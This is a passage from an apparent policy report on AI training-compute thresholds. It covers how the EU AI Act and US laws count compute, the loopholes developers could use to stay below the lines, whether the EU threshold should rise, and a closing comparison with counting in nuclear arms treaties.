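Infrequent averaging can also reduce how much the model learns from each operation. Douillard and colleagues found no such loss with eight groups of chips, but their largest model had only 400 million parameters. Charles and colleagues at Google reported in 2025 that results got worse as the number of groups rose, though by less for larger models. They tested models of up to 10 billion parameters, so the loss for a much larger model trained across dozens of sites is uncertain.

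### Does distributed training end compute thresholds?

Clark has argued in the newsletter *Import AI* that distributed training undermines policies built on the assumption that advanced AI needs a few large clusters. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several providers so that each one sees too little to report. They also expect such runs to be harder to detect and shut down. The term comes from banking, where people split a large cash deposit into small ones to stay under a reporting limit.

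This is a strong objection to rules that count by building or by link, because a developer can now avoid both kinds of rule at a modest cost. It is much weaker against a threshold on training compute. The EU count covers the operations used to train a model wherever they take place, so a run split across three sites counts in full. Splitting may even raise the count slightly, if the developer needs extra operations to make up for the infrequent averaging. However, no single provider can confirm the developer's figure for the regulator.

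Kryś, Sharma and Egan think export controls remain relevant. A developer who spreads out a training run still has to obtain as many chips as before, or a few more.

Larger runs also need many more sites. A site with 700 H100s does about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. A restricted customer would need 42 such sites to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time, or about 50 if the run lost as much efficiency as INTELLECT-1 did when training across continents. Each additional operator also has to investigate its customer and might notice the pattern. A run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need only five or six sites. So the November rule makes the largest runs difficult to hide among unlinked data centres, but a customer could still hide a run at the EU threshold this way.

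## What counts as training compute in reporting laws?

A law that counts training compute does so wherever the chips are, so splitting a run among data centres doesn't lower the total. But developers do a lot of computing that is only partly training. They generate training data, train small test models, score answers with other models and keep adjusting a model after its release. A law has to include or exclude each of these, and the EU's definition is by far the most detailed.

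### What the EU counts

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to a recital, one of the Act's explanatory passages, this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under an annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

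| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other later training by the same company | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges in or starts from | Yes |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) | No |
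| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

The Commission counts compute more narrowly for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which it normally regards a model that generates language, images or video as "general-purpose". Only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts toward this threshold, so synthetic data generation is excluded. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it because the smallest models among its examples came from academic and non-profit researchers.

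Training after release also counts. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main pre-training run until people stop using it, and tells developers to keep monitoring its total compute. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could pass the threshold months later through further training, and its developer would then have two weeks to notify the Commission. A developer could object that the recital mentions only methods used "prior to deployment".

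### Where the exclusions are unclear

The exclusion for experiments covers compute that improved the model only through what people learned from it. If engineers use 10^24 FLOP to discover a better training technique and then apply it, that 10^24 FLOP doesn't count. Compute used in a failed attempt to generate synthetic data doesn't count either. But compute used to generate the discarded samples in a successful attempt does count, so a company could lower its total by describing a batch of rejected samples as a separate, failed experiment.

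Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's developer can leave out the compute that went into training the teacher, although running the teacher to produce private training data appears to count as synthetic data generation. Starting from existing weights gets the opposite treatment. A developer who begins with the weights of an 8 × 10^24 FLOP model has to count all 8 × 10^24, while one who distils the same model counts none of it. (How much capability a student can pick up this way is a matter for the next section.)

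Not all lawyers read the guidelines this way. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats a distilled variant as carrying its original model's compute and as general-purpose if the original was. That reading is hard to reconcile with the annex. It fits better with the Commission's broad notion of a single model, which may include a company's distilled version of its own model as a later stage. On that view, a company that distils its own large model keeps the large model's obligations, while a company that distils someone else's does not inherit them.

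In reinforcement learning, the compute used to update the model's parameters counts, and the compute used to generate its attempts at tasks probably counts too, as private synthetic data. The compute used to train the reward model, which scores those attempts, doesn't count. The list doesn't mention the compute used to run the reward model, but the general rule suggests including it because the scores shape the final model.

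The last exclusion is for recomputing activations, the intermediate results a chip needs to update a model. Developers short of memory often discard activations and calculate them again when needed. Recomputing all of them adds about a third to the arithmetic, so a run in which the chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations could properly count as 9 × 10^24.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers may use any method of estimation, and the Commission describes two. The first is the hardware formula from the first section, C = N × L × H × U, which multiplies the number of chips (N), the seconds they run (L), one chip's peak speed (H) and average utilisation (U). If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the chips differ in type, H is a weighted average.

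The second uses the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the text, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about four more. Both methods count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

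The Commission limits the second formula to some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of theirs. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the previous generation, the formula gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters and 8.6 × 10^25 with all of them. The first figure is close to the compute actually used, while the second would put the model far over the EU line.

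The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in a passage, which grows with the passage's length. In a footnote, the Commission treats this work as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the passage's length in tokens, a test that every large language model passes easily. The 2020 scaling-law paper that the Commission cites for the formula instead applies the test to a model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, which is far smaller than the parameter count. A model with a width of 16,000 does about 4% more work than the formula predicts on passages of 8,000 tokens, and about 67% more on passages of 128,000. Developers usually save long passages for the end of training, so the effect on the total tends to be small, but a developer who used them throughout could undercount substantially while following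 the Commission's recommended formula.

### A model just below 10^25

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 4% below the line. Now suppose that 5 trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and that the company generated them privately with another model of the same size. Generating text takes only forward passes, so the multiplier is 2 instead of 6:

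2 × (200 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The total rises to 1.16 × 10^25, which is over the line. The company could change the count in several ways without changing the size of the model or the number of training tokens:

| Source of the 5 trillion tokens | Generation that counts | Total | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote them | 0 | 9.6 × 10^24 | Below |
| Private, from a 200-billion-parameter model | 2 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^25 | Above |
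| The same data, made public | 0 | 9.6 × 10^24 | Below |
| Private, from a 30-billion-parameter model | 3 × 10^23 | 9.9 × 10^24 | Below |
| Private, the best fifth of 25 trillion generated | 1 × 10^25 | 1.96 × 10^25 | Above |

Publishing the data removes 2 × 10^24 FLOP from the count. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for a developer who collects text from the internet and can't tell which pages a model wrote, but much less sense for the company that generated the data and knows how much compute it used. The guidelines also don't specify when the data has to become public, or whether a download page that requires registration counts as public.

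Publishing the data gives competitors 5 trillion training tokens for free, so a company that wants to keep its data private may prefer a smaller generator. If the 30-billion-parameter model produces text of nearly the same quality, it is also cheaper, and an outsider could not tell whether the company chose it to save money or to stay below the threshold.

### What the 30% margin permits

A company that reports a figure R is stating that, in its best judgement, the true total is within 30% of R, or between 0.7R and 1.3R. The model with private synthetic data used 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, so any estimate from 8.9 × 10^24 to 1.66 × 10^25 is within the margin. If the estimate is exactly at the 10^25 threshold, the true total can be as high as 1.3 × 10^25.

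The margin matters only when there is real uncertainty, and synthetic data creates a lot of it. A company with complete records knows how many samples it discarded, but one that didn't keep track can honestly choose from a range of estimates. The margin therefore gives companies a small reason to keep poor records.

The European Commission expects developers to write down their assumptions and estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method. A developer that estimates 9.9 × 10^24 does not have to notify the Commission, which therefore would not automatically see estimates just below the threshold.

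### When one company modifies another's model

The Commission didn't want everyone who further trains an open-weight model to take on a developer's legal duties, so it set a one-third rule. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the legally responsible provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too.

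If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't, which is a third of the legal threshold in each case.

The two versions of the rule can give opposite answers. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson-1.0-Large model by continuing to train Qwen3.5-397B, at a cost of under $450,000 for the final run. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at once and that the final run took three weeks. At 40% utilisation, 368 chips would do about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in three weeks. If the original model took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the modification used about a sixth of that, and Thomson Reuters would not become the provider. If nobody could estimate the original's compute, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the run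 would be about 18 times the limit. The modifier therefore benefits from a high estimate of the original model's compute, which is unusual for a compute rule.

The rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk line. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The second company added only 31% of the original compute, so it isn't the provider of the new version, and the first company's count stays at 8 × 10^24. The gap exists for any original model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A company can't use the gap by hiring a contractor, because training done on the original provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute count. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one-third of the original compute.

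When several organisations train a model together, as in the previous section, the provider is usually the coordinator, which then has to add up the training compute used by all of them.

### The US definitions

American lawmakers chose a line ten times higher and wrote much shorter definitions.

| | EU AI Act | 2023 US executive order | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
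| Line | 10^25 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Later training | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts | As in California |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | As in California |
| Distillation | Teacher's training excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Apparently as in California |
| Who adds up | The provider, including some modifiers | The company developing the model | The developer | The developer |
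| Status in December 2026 | In force | Revoked in January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The executive order applied to models trained "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold and didn't define training further. A company could have read that to mean only the pre-training run. Leaving out later training would have made little difference in 2023, but the difference has grown as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning.

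California closed that gap in SB 53, which counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". It is still uncertain whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. If a developer uses 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data for it, the model exceeds 10^26 only if data generation counts as training. The EU's guidelines would settle this, but they have no force in California.

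California also treats modified models differently from the EU. A company becomes a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. This exempts a small firm that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a huge open-weight model. But if one company trains and releases a model using 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 6 × 10^25, the finished model has used 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP without either company reaching the threshold alone. If the compute were split in the same proportions around the EU's threshold, the EU's rules would cover the second company, because it added 75% of the original compute and would have to count the compute used to train the original model.

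The heaviest duties in California, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. The law has no equivalent rule for adding up affiliates' compute, although a regulator would probably be suspicious if two subsidiaries split the training of one model.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. It was the only one of these American texts to deal with distillation directly, and it set the limit in dollars because a student model can be powerful at a small fraction of 10^26 FLOP. Legislators seem to have dropped the clause when they adopted California's definition.

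### Should the EU raise its line?

The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, when only a few models were near it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that, by July 2025, France and Germany were pushing to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

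Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Its list ends with models from mid-2025, so the current number must be higher. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

Outsiders can count these models only roughly. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33, and when it infers compute from benchmark scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the 33 have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 or less, so their developers could report a figure at or below the line and stay within the 30% margin. The developer of one of the six, Inflection-2.5, said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the line, but Epoch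 AI put the model at 1.0 × 10^25 because it performed better than a predecessor trained with that much.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed all but two of the 25 models with numerical estimates, leaving Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3. The two models from Mistral, a French company and the only EU developer on the list, are at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, which helps explain France's position. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by 2030.

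Those who want a higher threshold can cite the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission reads this as a moving standard. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP while objecting to a proposed American threshold of 10^25, which he said would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By his figure, a model at the EU threshold has had about 1% as much training compute as the leading models.

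The argument for keeping the threshold where it is depends on what a model can do, regardless of what its rivals can do. At the rate of algorithmic progress given in the first section, a 10^25 run today achieves what would have taken about 1.6 × 10^26 three years ago, several times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. A model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack is still dangerous when a stronger one exists. On this view, a fixed threshold already becomes stricter about capability each year, which is a problem only if the models it catches are safe.

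A company whose model is just over the compute threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the wide gap between it and the leading models would help its case. But the company has to supply the evidence, and its obligations continue unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission looks at the model's capabilities before any mitigation, so promising good safeguards isn't enough.

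The Commission could change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole AI Act, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to an update. EU legislators amended other parts of the Act in May, and in September *Beyond Training* still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) mentions no change to the threshold in his account of the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate on the Act.

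## Can a developer stay under a training-compute line without losing capability?

One advantage of using training compute as a threshold, according to Heim and Koessler, is that it is hard to circumvent. They argue that a developer can adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much safer, but that a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model. They limit the claim about compute to "a given model architecture and training algorithm", but developers keep changing both, and many start from an existing model.

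*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get more capability from less counted compute: fine-tuning models, reusing them (which includes distillation), enlarging them, and using more compute when they run. Reinforcement learning has since become at least as important. These routes differ in how much counted compute they save and in whether they depend on a model whose own training compute was above the threshold.

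### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected data. Moving training into this stage lowers the compute count only under rules that exclude fine-tuning, as President Biden's executive order may have done. The EU and California include it.

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate normal fine-tuning from retraining in disguise, and proposed a dividing line at 15% of the original training compute. They based it on a figure of 14.4%, which is easy to mistake for an experimental result. In fact they calculated it from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and which relates compute to loss, a model's prediction error. The loss in that work varies by about 1%, so they looked for a 2% fall to be 95% sure of a real improvement:

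0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

By this calculation, 14.4% more pre-training lowers the loss by 2%. Nobody fine-tuned a model to test this, and the calculation assumes that an operation of fine-tuning achieves as much as one of pre-training, when it can achieve far more. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute. So 15% is a reasonable guess at when additional general training becomes detectable, but a model can gain a new ability well before that.

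Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the count, partly because in 2024 it usually took about 1% of pre-training compute. It is no longer safe to assume the share is that small. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, came from its base model, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer* page puts the additional training for the next version, Composer 2.5, at 85% of total compute, or 5.7 times the base. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, against 69.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

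Cursor used a lot of compute to get this result. Moonshot's figures of 32 billion active parameters and roughly 30 trillion training tokens imply about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model. If that is 15% of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Office assumed in July 2025 that nobody had yet modified a model heavily enough to become the provider of a systemic-risk model. Cursor seems to have made such a modification within a year.

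### Reusing and enlarging models

A developer can also use old models to speed up the training of a new one. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which may surpass them. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the new agent matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps and finished 42% ahead. In "reincarnation", a developer uses a previously trained agent to start a new round of reinforcement learning. This took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old agent and 2 to 5 times less to surpass it. These agents learned games and simulated tasks, so the savings may not carry over to large language models.

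Merging models takes even less training. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a spring 2024 Hyperdimensional essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to combine open-source models into one that beat each of them on benchmarks. Ball noted that it was unclear how widely the method would work. The EU counts the compute used to produce the weights being merged, but the other methods can lower the EU count, and none of them needs a model above the threshold.

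Model expansion means copying a trained model's parameters into a larger model, adding untrained ones, and continuing the training. The larger model learns faster because some of its parameters are already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves 20 to 76% of training compute, but the 76% figure comes from an image classifier. The same method saved 60% on a small GPT model and 39% on BERT-Base, an early language model. Another method saved 45% on BERT-Base and 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. None of these models has more than a few hundred million parameters, so a developer planning a run of 10^25 FLOP couldn't rely on these figures.

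Unlike fine-tuning, expanding a small trained model into a larger one reduces the total compute needed. In one set of experiments, expanded models matched ordinary ones with about half the compute, and training the small starting model took only 1% of the total. The developer's count would therefore be lower even under a law that adds up every stage. Expansion also doesn't require a counted model.

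### Distillation

A 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind cites DistilBERT as an early example of a distilled model. It kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos add Orca, which used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA, which used a fiftieth of its teacher's.

They conclude that reuse can cut compute by up to about a factor of ten for comparable capability. That estimate looks too high for distillation, because most of their examples compare the size or cost of the student and teacher models without establishing that the two are equally capable. In their plot of distilled and ordinary models by performance, the best distilled models need 60% less compute for the same result, a 2.5-fold reduction.

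Distillation needs a teacher model, but the teacher may be below the line. If it is above, its developer should already have reported it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could get around this by training an "incognito" teacher above the line, never releasing it, and selling only the student. Whether that works depends on whether regulators check models that stay inside the company.

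A newer technique makes the distinction between teacher and student less clear. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for different subjects, then distilled their skills into a single model. If the specialists are "teachers", the EU guidelines appear to leave their training out of the final model's count, even though the same company trained all the models.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

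The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers compare GPT-4o with o1-high, which they believe OpenAI built by training GPT-4o further to reason:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 50% | 95% |

They estimate that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would hardly have changed the scores. OpenAI hasn't published the figures. Training alone also doesn't explain the whole gain, because o1-high reasons for longer before it answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

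*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model with 42 billion active parameters. It was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Xiaomi then spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning, and the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

At $2 per chip-hour, the $2.6 million buys 1.3 million hours on H100s. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, because they spend much of the time generating text. That would give between 2 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3 to 12% of the pre-training compute. Excluding an intermediate stage of training, the model's total stays under 10^25 FLOP. For pre-training, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% of peak speed, which would put the cost of pre-training at $12 million to $28 million.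 Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for a larger share of the money than of the operations, and a FLOP count understates how much developers are investing in it.

Developers now divide their compute very differently. Composer's 85% also includes continued pre-training on code, so it isn't directly comparable to MiMo's figure. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the ideal share of a fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. Those models are tiny, but the trend fits what large developers have done. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and improved its models for 18 months through post-training alone.

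Reinforcement learning gives a developer below the line a lot of capability while adding little to its compute count, and it doesn't require a counted model. But developers above the line get the same benefit, so it doesn't close the gap with them.

### Spending more compute on each answer

A model can also make up for less training by reasoning longer or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. After that the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In those fields a program can often check which attempt is right. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) points out that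 in many earlier uses of language models, checking an answer was about as hard as producing it, which made repeated attempts less useful.

Using more compute at inference adds nothing to training compute and needs no model above the line, but the developer must spend the extra compute on every answer. By Pistillo and Villalobos's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations per token, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses about 10^12. To match the larger model, the smaller one would need 10^13 to 10^14 operations per token of its final answer, which is 10 to 100 times what the larger model uses. After 1 trillion to 11 trillion final-answer tokens, the extra inference compute would equal the training compute saved.

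A popular chatbot would soon pass that point, so its owner would do better to train the larger model. A hacking group or an in-house research team may never reach it. The method therefore suits a few valuable or dangerous uses better than a mass-market product. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect the cost to deter developers, although Epoch AI points out that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly.

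Here is what each saving would mean for a model with a count of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, if it held at that scale:

| Route | Estimated saving | Ordinary training run it could match, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, if the law adds it in | None by itself | 9 × 10^24 |
| Expansion | 20 to 76% | 1.1 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Distillation | 60% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Kickstarting and reincarnation | 2 to 15 times | 1.8 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 |
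| Post-training improvements, including some reinforcement learning | 5 to 20 times | 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 |
| More inference | About 100 times | 9 × 10^26 |

The post-training range comes from studies that Heim and Koessler cite. Most of these savings come from small or old models, and the savings overlap, so they should not be multiplied. Even so, a developer has several ways to match the capability of a run at least twice the size of its own.

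### Has anyone done this to avoid a rule?

There is no documented case of a developer using a loophole to stay under a training-compute line. Pistillo and Villalobos present all the routes they describe as potential loopholes and don't name a developer that has used one to escape regulation.

Large-scale gaming should produce a cluster of models just below a threshold and a gap just above it. Epoch AI's published list can't reveal such a cluster at 10^25 because it covers only models that are, or may be, above that line. Its estimates are also too rough to reveal a cluster at 9 × 10^24. Only two models had passed 10^26 by mid-2025, too few to reveal a gap. Developers don't seem to be stopping at the EU's 10^25 line, since Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon cross it.

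DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the most suspicious compute figure. It has 49 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, only 6% below the EU threshold of 10^25. But a developer trying to stay under the threshold would have left more room, because pre-training on 34 trillion tokens would reach it, and later training could easily have used the remaining 6%. MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Kimi K2.5 are also somewhat below the threshold. All three models come from Chinese companies, which have had limited access to advanced chips, and that is a simpler explanation than a wish to avoid the EU's requirements.

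Developers' statements also suggest that cost drives their choices. Cursor advertises Composer as its "most price efficient coding model", and Xiaomi presents reinforcement learning as a way to make models more capable. Neither mentions a regulatory threshold. Those who found the EU line too low, including the French and German governments, openly asked for a higher one.

Developers disclose less than they used to. DeepSeek published the chip-hours for V3, but according to Tech Jacks Solutions it has not disclosed V4's training compute. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 and confirmed the connection only after users found references to it, so at first outsiders couldn't have known which base model's compute to add. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that most well-known commercial models came without a FLOP figure. But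 the secrecy began before the rules. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, seven months before the US executive order.

The evidence shows only ordinary efficiency. By the test in the first section, these developers would probably have made the same choices without a threshold. This is only weakly reassuring, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no regime has an independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

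### A first filter, or a cost developers already cut?

Ball's main objection applies even if nobody tries to evade the rules. Compute costs money, so developers would want to use less of it even without a law. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow, even though US law regulates them more strictly as they do. A compute threshold therefore gives developers one more reason to economise. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about researchers, who get credit for methods that need less computation. They also show that a small specialised model can beat a large general one. On a test of outlining objects in images, a skill with military uses such as targeting, a specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 and a general one with 3 billion scored 73.4.

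Ball thought regulators would have to either keep raising the line until it covered only the largest companies, which he thought already took safety seriously, or leave it unchanged and end up regulating much of the industry. He considered both options bad. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, which supports his concern about the second option. Ball preferred to stop using compute to decide which models to regulate, though he would accept reporting requirements at the frontier.

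Defenders such as Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold is only a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Routine efficiency gains don't defeat that purpose as long as the most capable models still use the most compute. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers expect that pattern to continue, despite their criticisms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that training compute should not be used alone and that, if regulators use it at all, it may work best as a cheap initial screen. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

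According to growth rates cited by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, while leading developers use 4 to 5 times more compute each year. A company that stays at 10^25 FLOP can therefore build a better model every year and still fall further behind the leaders. This means the threshold works for finding the leaders, but less well for finding every model that could do serious harm.

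A developer that stays near the line may also lose less capability than these growth rates suggest. If Sacks was right to put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, they had roughly a hundred times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Together, the two growth rates imply that leading developers make progress equivalent to 8 to 30 times more compute each year, so a hundredfold gap should have put DeepSeek 16 to 27 months behind. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports DeepSeek's own estimate of 3 to 6 months, but says the gap felt longer. Sacks's figure may be too high, or benchmarks may understate the gap. V4 may also owe much of its ability to later training and other models' outputs, which a pre-training count leaves out.

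## What happened when nuclear treaties counted launchers and warheads?

AI developers have found ways to get more capability from each counted operation, and missile designers once did much the same with launchers. Between 1972 and 2010 the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) signed four agreements that each counted long-range nuclear weapons differently:

| Agreement | What it counted | Main limit per side | What it left out |
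|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | No new land-based launchers; on submarines, 710 for the US and 950 for the Soviet Union | Warheads and bombers |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers and bombers, with lower limits for multiple-warhead types | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | The total number of warheads, and the Backfire bomber |
| START I, 1991 | Warheads, at a fixed number for each type of missile or bomber | 6,000 | Many of the weapons on bombers |
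| New START, 2010 | Actual warheads on missiles, and one per bomber | 1,550 | Nearly all bomber weapons, and warheads in storage |

### SALT I: counting launchers

A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. Under SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), each side would check the other with its own satellites and similar means. Satellites can photograph a silo but can't count the warheads on the missile inside.

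That mattered because both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers in both 1972 and 1979. By 1979, 550 of them held Minuteman III missiles with up to three warheads each, and another 496 held Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten. If each of the other launchers held one warhead, the total was roughly 7,300 warheads.

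The US Defense Department estimated that in mid-1972 the United States had about 5,700 warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500, including bomber weapons. By September 1990 the totals were 10,563 and 10,271, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the US government's explanation of START I. The later figures leave out many bomber weapons, so the real increase was larger.

This growth began before SALT I. The United States first tested Poseidon in 1968 and was already deploying missiles with multiple warheads when it signed the agreement. Woolf (2023) writes in *The Past and Future of Bilateral Nuclear Arms Control* that the two governments agreed to cap launchers but did not restrain the new technology. The Soviet programme came later. By June 1979 the Soviet Union had 752 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, 48 more than in November 1978.

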